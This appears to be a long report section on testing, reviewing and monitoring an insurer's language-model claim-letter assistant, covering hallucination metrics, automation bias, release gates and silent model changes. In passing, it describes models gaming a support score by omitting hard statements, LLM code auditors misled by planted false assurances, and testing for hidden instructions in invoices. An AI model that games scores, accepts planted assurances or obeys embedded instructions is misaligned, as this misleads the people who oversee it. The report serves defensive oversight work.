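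Scores from different studies are a poor basis for ranking detectors. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, show that the same prediction can score from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether annotators marked characters, words, names or whole sentences. The labels may also measure the wrong thing. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) describes automated labels that record whether an answer matches a reference text, when the benchmark is meant to test whether the answer is true. An insurer should compare detectors on its own letters, with deliberately added errors.

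### What a supported letter can still get wrong

A grounding check does not test whether the source documents are accurate or the right ones to use. Every sentence in a letter may be fully supported even if the assistant relied on another customer's policy, last year's wording, a forged invoice or a typing error in the claim file. In the cardiology study, 37 of the refuted claims followed a different edition of the guideline from the one in the search index. That index held the edition the researchers wanted, but if an insurer's index is out of date, the check will reject correct letters and accept outdated ones. Rule-based checks on the policy number and dates can catch some of these errors.

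The documents may also be incomplete. Suppose the customer paid for an extra that covers pipe repairs, but the insurer recorded it in a separate file that the search doesn't reach. The refusal to pay the £400 would then be wrong, even though it agrees with every passage given to the judge.

Omissions can even raise the letter's score. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can increase its share of supported statements by dropping the difficult ones. If a letter has eight statements and only the one about the exclusion is wrong, its score is 87.5%. Deleting that statement raises the score to 100% but leaves the letter with no explanation of why the insurer won't pay for the pipe. So the insurer still needs the separate check for missing facts.

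### Claims the assistant should decline

Sometimes the file doesn't contain the fact the assistant needs. If the policy schedule for claim 1047 has no page showing the excess, the assistant should say so and pass the claim to a handler. An assistant that fills in £250 because many policies have that excess is guessing, even if the figure turns out to be correct.

Models differ widely in how often they guess. For its test of factual knowledge, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

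$$\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{not attempted}}$$

This rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not get right. The lowest rate in autumn 2026 was 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) had reported 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The firm removed some questions from the test in October, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but that seems unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

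A model can have a low rate even if it answers few questions correctly. The next lowest rate, 8%, belonged to a very small model, LFM3-1.7B. Suppose two models are each asked 1,000 questions. The first gets 790 right, gets 105 wrong and declines 105, for a rate of 50%. The second gets 300 right, gets 56 wrong and declines 644, for a rate of 8%.

Scoring affects whether guessing pays. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer costs nothing, a model should always guess. If a wrong answer costs $k$ points and declining scores zero, guessing pays only when the chance of being right is above

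$$\frac{k}{1+k}$$

The Artificial Analysis test subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one, so the threshold for answering is 50%. An insurer that considers a wrong letter nine times as bad as a right one is good would set the penalty $k$ at 9, and the assistant should then decline unless it is at least 90% likely to be right. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models scored only slightly above zero, on a scale from −100 to 100, on the original version of the test in November 2025. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 67 on the current version.

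These results concern facts that a model has to recall, so they can't show whether the claim assistant will detect a missing page. The insurer has to test that with its own claims. A tester can copy complete claims and remove one necessary fact from each copy, such as the excess, the date of the loss or the plumber's report. The assistant should settle the complete claim and refer the incomplete one to a handler. The report should say how often the assistant settles incomplete claims and how often it refers complete ones, because an assistant that refers every claim makes no errors of the first kind but saves no work.

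## Human review, and how several controls combine

When the assistant refers a claim or a check flags a letter, a claims handler decides what happens next. At the household insurer, a handler also approves every ordinary letter before it goes out. Many regulated firms treat this approval as their main safeguard. Like any other control, it has a detection rate and a false alarm rate that an insurer can measure.

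### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's recommendations without checking them properly. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, researchers first described it in aviation and later in medicine. It leads to two kinds of error, and *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) gives the standard definitions. People make an error of commission when they follow incorrect advice, as when a handler approves a draft that wrongly offers £2,950 for claim 1047. They make an error of omission when they miss a problem that the system didn't flag, as when a handler overlooks a forged invoice because the fraud software raised no warning.

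Lawyers sometimes also use "commission" and "omission" for faults in a document. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which is about legal drafting, calls something wrong on the page a commission and something missing from it an omission. A handler can make either kind of reviewing error with either kind of fault.

### Experiments with wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from GPT-4o. Half the physicians received error-free recommendations, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Reviewers who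 didn't know which group a physician belonged to then scored the answers.

The physicians who received faulty advice scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 8.3 to 19.7. The group with faulty advice also put the right diagnosis first in 76% of cases, compared with 91% for the others.

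The average includes three cases without errors, so if the whole drop came from the faulty cases, it averaged about 28 points on those. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted the model. But both groups had AI advice, so the trial can't show how the physicians would have done alone, and some of the gap may reflect good advice helping one group rather than bad advice harming the other.

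*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found a much larger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. A handler who sees only good drafts in the first few weeks may come to trust the claim assistant in the same way.

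In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied errors that a model had made by itself. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions. They could then revise their answers after seeing the answers and sources given by CORA, an assistant that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

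But an insurer also needs to know how well the physicians checked CORA, which can be calculated from the published counts. CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, and the physicians ended with the right answer in only 31 of those (34%). CORA was right in 644, and the physicians still ended with a wrong answer in 67 of those (10%). If they had copied CORA every time, they would have scored 87.5%.

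*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a similar result from a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues. Physicians with AI did better than physicians with conventional resources, but not clearly better than the AI alone. A firm therefore can't assume that adding a qualified person makes the final output more accurate.

Pathologists did much better in a trial of an AI model that reads lung tissue images. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports 5,264 readings by eight pathologists with the model's help. In 477 readings, the pathologist replaced a wrong diagnosis with a right one. In 12, the pathologist adopted a wrong prediction and did worse as a result. Those 12 are 10% of the 120 readings in which the model was wrong, which is a fairer measure than their 0.2% share of all readings. A 10% rate is still good, perhaps because the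 pathologists had the original tissue in front of them.

People may also defer less in ordinary work than in experiments. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, researchers could hardly distinguish the notes of specialists who had received a chatbot's report from those of specialists who hadn't. This is evidence that the specialists didn't copy the reports wholesale, but it doesn't show how many errors they would have caught.

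### Lawyers and claims handlers

There seem to be no similar experiments with auditors, lawyers or claims handlers, so the evidence there is mostly individual cases. The best-known legal case is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a lawyer filed a brief citing cases that a chatbot had invented. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a later dispute in which a lawyer filed invented cases without catching them and the trial court relied on them in its order, which an appeal court then vacated. Such cases show that two professional checks can miss the same error, but not how often this happens, because nobody counts the invented citations that lawyers remove before filing.

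*You Know Who Really Hates AI* (Property Insurance Coverage Law, 2026) reports the account of Ahmad Jackson, who worked in the claims department of a large insurer. He found invented details in AI-generated claim summaries and sometimes passed them on to claimants or their lawyers before noticing. This is one person's testimony, but it shows how a tool that only summarises, and so counts as "support" under the NAIC's definitions, can affect what customers are told.

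Human reviewers, like model judges, have trouble noticing missing facts. *From Process to Evidence* argues that the only way to find them is to redo the work, which is a little too pessimistic for claim letters, where a checklist helps. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians found only 50.4% of omissions, even with the source document beside them. In another, twelve radiologists had the easier task of finding missing words and caught between 42% and 92% of them. The best model judge that Fox and colleagues tested caught about 37% of omissions, so people may do somewhat better, though the tasks were different.

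### What a person can add

Human checking removes many errors when the reviewer knows what the text should contain. The review *For the record* reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech-recognition software from 63.6% to 7.8%. A doctor who has just spoken to the patient can see that the software has transcribed a drug name wrongly. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes an audit of 50 drafts that found one fabricated detail, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the least experienced left it in. One error is not enough to estimate a detection rate.

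A person may also know something the model doesn't. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that radiologists performed better when given information about the patient's context, but that AI predictions didn't improve their performance on average. They argue that full automation may therefore not be best, even with an accurate model.

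The strongest reason to keep claims handlers is that they can find out things that aren't in the claim file. The customer in claim 1047 wrote that the pipe "had been dripping a bit since Christmas". A handler can ring her or the plumber and ask what that means, but a model judge that reads only the file can't settle the question, however capable it is. Handlers may also recognise a builder who has sent suspicious invoices before, or realise that a distressed customer needs a phone call instead of a letter. They can leave the arithmetic to ordinary code.

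### Approval in name only

The American health insurer Cigna became the standard example of human review that may have been superficial. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) reported in ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims* that the company's doctors were rejecting claims without opening the patients' files. Over two months, they spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each case. "We literally click and submit," one former company doctor said. The software, PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), was not generative AI, but the division of work was similar to the claim assistant's, with software selecting an outcome and a qualified person approving it.

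Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. In *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), they allege that Cigna's physicians used PxDx to deny thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review". In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm" and that Cigna's decisions on the plaintiffs' claims broke the federal law on employee benefits.

On 31 March 2025, the court dismissed one of the benefits-law claims for all six plaintiffs and two other claims for three of them. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that the judge agreed with Cigna that those three lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment. The rest of the case continued. In May 2026, the court extended the deadlines for gathering evidence, and on 24 August both sides asked for more time in *Joint Stipulation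 and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Three years after the lawsuit began, it was still unsettled whether the doctors' reviews were adequate.

Before the outcome is known, an insurer can use software to record whether a handler opened the policy, how long the letter was on the screen and whether the handler changed anything. These records can prove that nobody read the letters carefully, as when a handler approves 40 in a minute, but they can't prove that someone did, because a file can stay open while the handler is away.

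### Designing the review queue

A handler who works out the payment for claim 1047 before seeing the draft has a figure to compare with the £2,950. Liu and Gao cite earlier research in which people relied less on an AI's recommendation if they had to decide first. Deciding first is only a partial remedy. All the physicians in the dermatology study did so, but they still gave up the right answer in 17 of the 48 decisions in which they began with it and then saw a wrong one from CORA. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, AI advice helped both as a first opinion and as a second, so the evidence for a strict order is not very strong.

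Judging first also uses up much of the time the assistant saves. The insurer could require it only for large payments, disputed exclusions and a random sample of other claims. The handler would only have to enter an amount and say which items the policy covers, without drafting a letter.

Showing sources has mixed effects. Chanda and colleagues asked the physicians whether each citation supported CORA's answer, then compared what they did next:

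| | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| **CORA right, physician first wrong: adopted CORA's answer** | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| **CORA wrong, physician first right: kept own answer** | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Sources seem to have helped physicians accept good advice and made bad advice harder to resist. But the researchers didn't assign the support at random. Physicians who already found an answer convincing may have judged its citations more generously, which could explain some of the effect. The numbers in the bottom row are also small.

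An insurer should still show sources, because people defer more when an output is harder to verify, as the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes. But if the assistant chooses the sources and has missed the exclusion for pipe repairs, it will probably display the clause that covers burst pipes, which makes the £2,950 look well supported. Ordinary code could display the full list of exclusions next to the items claimed, whatever the assistant cited.

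Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, had 101 American radiologists diagnose 20 cases each. Some had no AI, and the others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI. A diagnosis alone or a list of five possible diagnoses did not significantly improve accuracy.

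Spitzer and colleagues' figures give limited support to their conclusion that reasoning helps physicians notice the model's mistakes. When the model was wrong, radiologists followed it 30% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 25% to 31% with a bare diagnosis. GPT-4 was also right more often when it wrote out its reasoning, in 80% of cases compared with 75%. In cases where the model's correctness was the same in every format, the reasoning brought no significant benefit. The list of diagnoses was the riskiest format, since radiologists followed its first suggestion 63% to 80% of the time when that suggestion was wrong.

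There is better evidence for putting warnings on doubtful outputs. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, and its advice on three of them contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three language models of different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other, with an interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The trial tested the two cues together, so it can't separate their effects. The traffic light also relies on a panel of model judges, so a fault that all three overlook could get a green light.

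The insurer can also plant faulty letters in the handlers' queue, much as airport software adds images of weapons to X-rays of luggage. There seems to be no published trial of this method with text from language models, but it would let the insurer estimate the share of faults that handlers catch. If handlers correct 30 of 40 planted faults, their detection rate is 75%, with a 95% interval from 60% to 86%. Handlers should know that the insurer does this, though not which letters it has altered, and the software must stop planted letters from reaching customers. If handlers find most of the planted faults but the log shows no corrections to the assistant's drafts in six months, the drafts are probably good.

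Planting faults might also help handlers stay alert. If only one letter in a thousand is faulty, a handler gains almost nothing from reading the next one carefully. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research that concluded that the pay needed for consistent oversight rises sharply as an AI system becomes more reliable.

### Multiplying miss rates

Suppose the insurer sends 10,000 letters, of which 3%, or 300, are faulty. It runs a rule checker that catches 71% of faults and a panel of model judges that catches 87%, the rates from the clinical study of planted faults. The checker misses 29% and the judges miss 13%. If the two fail independently, the share that both miss is

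$$0.29 \times 0.13 \approx 3.8\%$$

or about 11 letters. The result could be very different if the misses are related:

| How the misses are related | Faulty letters that both controls miss |
|---|---|
| They never miss the same letter | 0 |
| As in the clinical study, where the two together caught 97% | 9 |
| Independent | 11 |
| Correlation of 0.3 | 25 |
| The judges miss only letters that the checker also misses | 39 |

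Together, the clinical controls did slightly better than they would have if their misses were independent, because their weaknesses were mostly different. Both were weak at catching misreported values, and about a fifth of those got past both. If half of the insurer's 300 faults were misreported values, about 30 would get past both controls instead of nine.

### What the flags do to the reviewers

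The two controls flag 291 of the 300 faulty letters. With a false alarm rate of 6%, they also flag about 580 of the 9,700 good ones. Handlers then examine about 870 letters, two-thirds of which are good. Reviewing them at ten minutes each takes roughly 145 hours, including 97 hours on good letters.

A flag helps only if the handler finds and corrects the fault. If handlers correct 90% of the flagged faults, 29 still go out with the nine unflagged ones, for a total of 38. If they correct 65%, the rate at which the dermatology physicians kept a right answer when CORA gave a wrong one, the total is 111. A third automatic check could prevent at most nine of those errors, so an insurer in this position would gain much more from improving the review.

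Making the judges stricter could reduce the number of faults that get fixed. Suppose a new prompt raises the combined detection rate from 97% to 99% but also raises the false alarm rate from 6% to 20%. The handlers now receive about 2,240 letters, and the same 145 hours allow less than four minutes for each. If the rush and the many false alarms reduce their correction rate from 90% to 70%, they fix 208 faults instead of 262. The correction rates are invented, but a fall is plausible. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, summarises earlier research which found that people under mental load are more likely to skip independent checks.

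Falling staff numbers make this more pressing. TechSpot reports that employment among American claims adjusters fell by 21% between May 2025 and May 2026. An insurer that has cut its claims team should recalculate how many letters each remaining handler can review. *For the record* mentions a simulation in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit one draft note. None of these studies sets a safe daily limit, but the insurer can use planted faults to help find its own. If the detection rate drops when handlers review more than 50 letters a day, the limit should be below 50. On busy days, the software should delay letters rather than shorten the reviews.

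The roughly 9,130 unflagged letters contain nine faults, about one in a thousand. Handlers would need more than 1,500 hours to read them all. It may be better to spend most of that time on flagged letters and expensive claims, and to read a random sample of the rest for kinds of fault that neither control can detect.

### Why controls fail together

Two controls that use the same model may miss the same fault, and an update from the supplier can suddenly change both. Choosing a judge from a different model family helps less than one might expect, as the experiments with true-or-false statements showed. Ordinary code is a good control to pair with a language model because it fails for different reasons.

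Controls can also fail together when they rely on the same evidence. If the search returns last year's policy, the assistant, the judge and a handler who reads only the retrieved pages will all reach the same wrong conclusion. In the court case with the invented citations, the trial court similarly relied on authorities from the lawyer's own filing. At least one control should get its information directly from the source. For example, a rule check can query the policy database, and a handler can open the customer's original claim instead of the assistant's summary.

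People find it hard to account for this overlap. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists treated the AI's prediction and their own information as independent, although both came partly from the same images. Similarly, if a handler and a judge both accept a letter after reading the same faulty summary, their two approvals provide little more assurance than one.

Finally, a second checker may fail because it has seen the first one's verdict. Liu and Gao tested this with language models that looked for security holes in computer code. They ran 16,572 audits with 11 model configurations, using notes on the code from a conventional analysis tool. In some audits, they replaced a true note with a false assurance that a missing safety check was present. Some models accepted the assurance, which lowered their detection of real security holes by up to 19 points. False alarms, which reported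 that a check was missing when it was present, never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models tended to look for the check and find it.

Telling the models to be sceptical didn't reliably fix this. Verifying each note against the code in a separate request, then showing the model which notes had failed, worked better. When the notes contained false assurances, this raised one model's accuracy by 12 points. A second model gained about half as much, which could have been chance. These results come from models checking code, but a human handler who sees "passed all checks" at the top of a draft letter has a similar reason not to check it.

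The insurer could therefore hide the automatic verdicts until the handler has recorded a decision. The queue should also include some unflagged letters, or the handler will know that every letter in it is suspect. The drawback of hiding the verdicts is that a warning seen in advance can help, as it did in the traffic-light trial. A reasonable compromise is to show the warning after the handler's first decision, let the handler change that decision, and log both.

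The insurer can find out how often its controls fail together by running all of them, including review by the handlers, on the same set of letters with planted faults and counting the letters that pass every control. At ten minutes each, 300 faulty letters would take the handlers 50 hours. If none of the 300 passes every control, the upper limit on the combined miss rate is about 1% for those kinds of fault.

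## Releasing a new version and watching it in use

The insurer has so far measured error rates and detection rates for only one version of the claim assistant. Developers of conventional software check a new version with a regression suite, a set of tests that the old version passed and the new one should also pass. If someone changes the discount in the premium calculator, tools can trace which other functions use it and run only the tests for those, but nobody can trace which letters a sentence in a prompt will affect.

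In April 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, added an instruction to its coding assistant, Claude Code, to keep its messages short. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regressions. After users complained, the company ran a broader set of evaluations, and one of them showed that the instruction had made the code worse, with a 3% drop for two models, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Anthropic removed the instruction four days after release.

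The insurer should therefore rerun its whole test set after every change. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) lists the triggers as a new supplier or model version, a new prompt template or search ranking, and any major update to the documents. Changes to settings should also trigger a rerun. In March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code to reduce delays, then reversed the change about five weeks later because users preferred better answers to faster ones.

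Changing one thing at a time also helps. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assurance*, warn that teams often rewrite their prompts while moving to a new model and then can't tell which change caused a problem. They recommend testing the new model with the old prompts first.

### A rule for releasing or rejecting

A release gate is a fixed set of thresholds that a new version must meet before it goes into use. Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, describes one for an assistant that answers questions about marketing data. It has five measures:

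| Measure | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Task success: tests with a useful answer and no detected problem | At least 80% |
| Context: follow-up questions where the assistant keeps track of the conversation | At least 90% |
| Latency: the time within which 95% of answers arrive | Under 15 seconds |
| Safety: attacks and harmful requests that the assistant handles properly | At least 95% |
| Evidence: answers that cite a source, among those that need one | At least 80% |

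A version that meets all five goes into use. If any measure falls below 70% of its threshold, the gate rejects the version. Anything in between goes on hold for people to examine. As short pseudocode:

```python
def gate(result, threshold):
    scores = [result[m] / threshold[m]
              for m in ("success", "context", "safety", "evidence")]
    scores.append(threshold["latency"] / result["latency"])  # lower is better
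    if min(scores) < 0.70:
        return "reject"
    if min(scores) < 1:
        return "hold"
    return "release"
```

The line for latency corrects the paper's pseudocode, in which a higher number is better for every measure, including latency. Followed literally, the pseudocode would reject a version for answering in under 10.5 seconds and hold one for answering in under 15, so it would have released none of the versions in the study. The real gate released nearly all of them, so the software in use must have handled latency correctly. Because a gate is ordinary code, an insurer can unit-test it with made-up results just above and below each threshold.

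### What 38 runs showed

Maiorano ran the gate 38 times in four weeks, on more than 20 internal releases, while the main test set grew from 59 scenarios to 133. The gate released 36 builds (versions of the software) and rejected two. Both rejected builds cited a source in only 50% of the answers that needed one, below the rejection line of 56%. They passed the other four measures, with 100% task success, so the gate would have released both if it hadn't checked for citations.

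This is a good argument for measuring evidence separately, but it is weak evidence of how well the gate handles difficult decisions. The rejected builds were the first two in the series, and no later build failed any measure or was put on hold. The study therefore has no close call and no example of a good system getting worse. Removing any of the other four measures would not have changed any of the gate's decisions. The paper calls the two builds severe failures because of the measure that rejected them, and it has no separate evidence of how users would have fared.

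The growing test set also makes the results hard to compare over time. Task success fell slightly during the four weeks, which Maiorano attributes to harder scenarios. That is plausible, but the builds may also have become worse. Running the old and new builds on the current test set would have shown whether they had.

Each extra scenario added about six seconds, so rerunning the full set of 133 took roughly 13 minutes. At that speed, an insurer could run 1,000 claims in under two hours.

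### Two people, a model judge and the gate

Maiorano also had two people and a model judge review 60 answers without seeing the automatic verdicts. Forty of the answers had passed the automatic checks and 20 had failed. The paper gives the judge's counts directly, and the counts for the two people follow from its agreement figures:

| Reviewer | Accepted, of 40 that passed | Accepted, of 20 that failed |
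|---|---|---|
| Model judge | 31 | 13 |
| First person | 34 | 14 |
| Second person | 36 | 18 |

The second person accepted 90% of the answers in each group, so the kappa between that person and the automatic checks was zero. The kappa with the automatic checks was 0.17 for the first person and 0.13 for the judge. The two people agreed on 83% of the answers, but their kappa was only 0.36, and only four answers were rejected by both.

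Some of this disagreement is harmless. Sixteen of the 20 failures were answers that took too long, and the other four came from errors in routing or in extracting the measurements, none of which a reader could notice in the finished text. The judge also rejected nine answers that had passed the automatic checks, for faults such as invented product features, text that broke off and replies in the wrong language. Maiorano concludes that the two methods complement each other.

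The judge rejected nine answers that had passed the automatic checks, so the gate may be letting faults through. Average task success across the 38 runs was 98%, but if the judge was right about even half of the nine, the automatic checks missed faults in about one in ten of the answers they passed in this sample. The two human reviewers agreed too little for their verdicts to show how many of the nine were real faults.

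The study has one author and covers one marketing system before its launch. The thresholds come from the same system. Task success in earlier runs was 92% to 95%, and Maiorano set the threshold at 80% to leave a margin. This threshold would catch a collapse but not a decline from 95% to 82%.

### A gate for claim letters

For other fields, Maiorano suggests raising the safety threshold to 99% in medicine and checking in law that a cited source supports the statement. Lawyers could also wait longer for an answer. Claim letters need similar changes. The original evidence measure would pass a letter that cited the clause on pipe repairs when refusing to pay for the floor in claim 1047, because it contains a citation.

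An insurer's gate might look like this, with invented thresholds that a claims manager would have to approve:

| Measure | Release | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Critical errors in 628 random recent claims | 2 or fewer | 13 or more |
| Past incidents, 50 claims run ten times each | No critical error | The same claim fails twice |
| Invoices with hidden instructions | The assistant follows none | It follows any |
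| Reasons that the cited clause supports | At least 98% | Below 95% |
| Incomplete claims that go to a handler | At least 95% | Below 85% |
| Time to draft a letter | 95% within a minute | No limit |

Results between the two columns put the version on hold. The limit of two errors in 628 allows for chance, as explained in the section on sample sizes. The thresholds for payments, reasons and hidden instructions are much tighter than Maiorano's. The speed threshold is looser because a handler can work on another claim while waiting.

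The 70% rule doesn't suit strict thresholds. If 99% of payments had to be correct, the rejection line would be 69.3%, and a version that got a quarter of the payments wrong would be put on hold rather than rejected. Setting the rejection line by the number of errors is better.

The gate also shouldn't combine its measures into an average. Suppose a new version writes acceptable letters for 490 of 500 test claims, up from 480. One of its ten failures is a letter that wrongly refuses a £60,000 fire claim, which the old version handled correctly. The acceptance rate still rises by two percentage points, because that letter lowers it by only 0.2 points. The insurer needs a list of every claim that has gone from right to wrong, in order of severity.

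For this reason, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, recommend a separate threshold for each category of risk. They tried 25 programming prompts on seven Claude models. Database and authentication code stayed fairly stable across models, while output for tasks that required a fixed data format varied more. The test was small and partly manual, and they say they set their thresholds by intuition, so the results support using separate categories but not any particular threshold values.

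Strict rules also stop some good versions. If an assistant makes a critical error in one letter in 1,000, the 500 letters about past incidents have a 39% chance of containing at least one, so a single failure in the table leads to a hold rather than a rejection. During a hold, someone should read the letter and find the cause. Rerunning the test until it passes makes it easier for a bad version to get through. A version with five times that error rate has an 8% chance of passing a single test, but a 35% chance of passing at least once in five attempts.

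When a version passes, the insurer can still introduce it gradually. For the first week, the new version could run alongside the old one, drafting letters that no one sends. It could then handle 5% of claims, and later all of them. After the problems with Claude Code, Anthropic promised gradual rollouts and longer trial periods for changes that might reduce quality.

### When the supplier changes or retires a model

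Many suppliers let customers request a dated version of a model instead of the latest one. Hatzesberger and Nonneman (2025), in *Advanced Applications of Generative AI in Actuarial Science*, recommend using a dated version and recording it with every output. They used the July 2024 version of GPT-4o mini to extract injuries and their causes from workers' compensation claims, and stored its raw answers so that others could reproduce the later steps.

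OpenAI will shut down that version, along with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, on 14 January 2027. It announced this on 14 October 2026, giving three months' notice, although its policy is to give at least six months for generally available models unless safety or compliance concerns require less. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice in *Model deprecations*. It told customers on 30 September 2026 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would retire on 30 November, and requests to that model now fail.

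Sixty days is short for a regulated business that has to rerun its tests, recalibrate its model judge, adjust its prompts and get approval. An insurer can save time by testing each likely replacement as soon as the supplier releases it. It should also keep its test cases and results in its own files. OpenAI scheduled its evaluation tools for shutdown on 30 November 2026 and directed customers to Promptfoo.

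Providers can also remove settings. Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the version of its programming interface dated 21 October 2026, and requests that include it now return an error. An insurer that had tested its assistant at temperature zero would have to remeasure how much the letters vary.

A fixed version name doesn't guarantee fixed behaviour, because the supplier can still change the servers and software that run the model. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, looked for such changes from outside. Every hour, they sent the single letter "x" to 189 rented models from ten suppliers and asked for one token in reply, with the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens. These vary a little between identical requests, so the researchers compared averages over two consecutive periods of 24 requests:

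$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar{a}_i^{(1)} - \bar{a}_i^{(2)}\right|$$

Here $\bar{a}_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar{a}_i^{(2)}$ are the average log probabilities of token $i$ in the two periods, and $n$ is the number of tokens. A sudden large rise in $S$ suggests a change. Over more than four months, they found 37 suspected changes, or about 0.86 per model per year of tracking. None were in the 19 models that OpenAI served. No supplier confirmed a particular change, but Nebius replied that it makes changes regularly.

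Hourly checks on one model would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices. The method works only where the supplier returns log probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues could get them from 23% of the models they could reach on one large marketplace. The method also can't distinguish a harmless server upgrade from a change that ruins the letters, so an alarm should start a run of the full test set.

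The evidence for some reported silent changes is weak. Chishti and colleagues cite research in which the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. They describe this as happening without a version change, but Chauvin and colleagues point out that the research compared two openly different versions. In their own test, Chishti and colleagues saw a database function pass every check one day and fail one the next. They suspect a silent change, but ordinary variation between runs could also explain the failure.

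The insurer's own prompt can change without approval too. Chauvin and colleagues list three incidents in 2025 in which someone at xAI changed the prompt for the version of Grok on the social network X. The company blamed two of them on employees acting alone and one on a faulty update. Ordinary code can catch such a change by comparing the live prompt with the approved one every few minutes.

### Failures without an error message

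Ordinary monitoring records crashes, failed requests and delays. If the supplier's servers go down, an engineer gets an alert within minutes. A letter that offers £2,950 for claim 1047 triggers no alert, because the request succeeded and the reply arrived on time.

The best-documented failures of this kind come from Anthropic, mainly because it published detailed accounts of them. There seems to be no comparable account from an insurer. In August 2025, a routing error began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer texts. The error affected 0.8% of requests at first, but a routine change on 29 August made it much worse, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Two other faults overlapped with this one, and the model's name stayed the same throughout. One of those faults occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

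Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains why the company took weeks to find three faults affecting Claude. Its evaluations didn't detect them, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, so users' reports seemed to contradict each other. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

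In the first weeks, only 0.8% of requests went to the wrong servers. An insurer sending 500 test requests a day would have had about four misrouted, and could easily have missed the fault. Follow-up requests in a conversation tended to return to the same server, so some customers had far more trouble than others.

A fault in Claude Code in March 2026 was even harder to reproduce. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, the software was supposed to discard old reasoning once. Instead, it kept discarding reasoning for the rest of the session, and the assistant became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic reports that the fault got past human and automated code reviews, unit tests and end-to-end tests. To catch a similar fault in the claim assistant, the tester should include a claim that a handler opens in the morning and finishes after lunch.

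### Checking letters in use

Since no single signal detects every kind of failure, the insurer needs several:

| Signal | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Errors and delays | Outages, overloaded servers | A fluent letter with the wrong payment |
| Fixed claims, run daily | A changed model, prompt or search | New kinds of claim |
| Random sample of live letters | Changes in the assistant or the claims | Rare errors |
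| Handlers' corrections | Errors that handlers notice | Errors that they approve |
| Complaints and reopened claims | Harm that customers recognise | Overpayments and unnoticed underpayments |

Badagi and colleagues recommend running the full set of prompt tests at least once a day and investigating a decline of more than 5% over seven days. They act on a downward trend rather than a single bad run, which may be noise. The insurer shouldn't wait for a trend when an error is critical.

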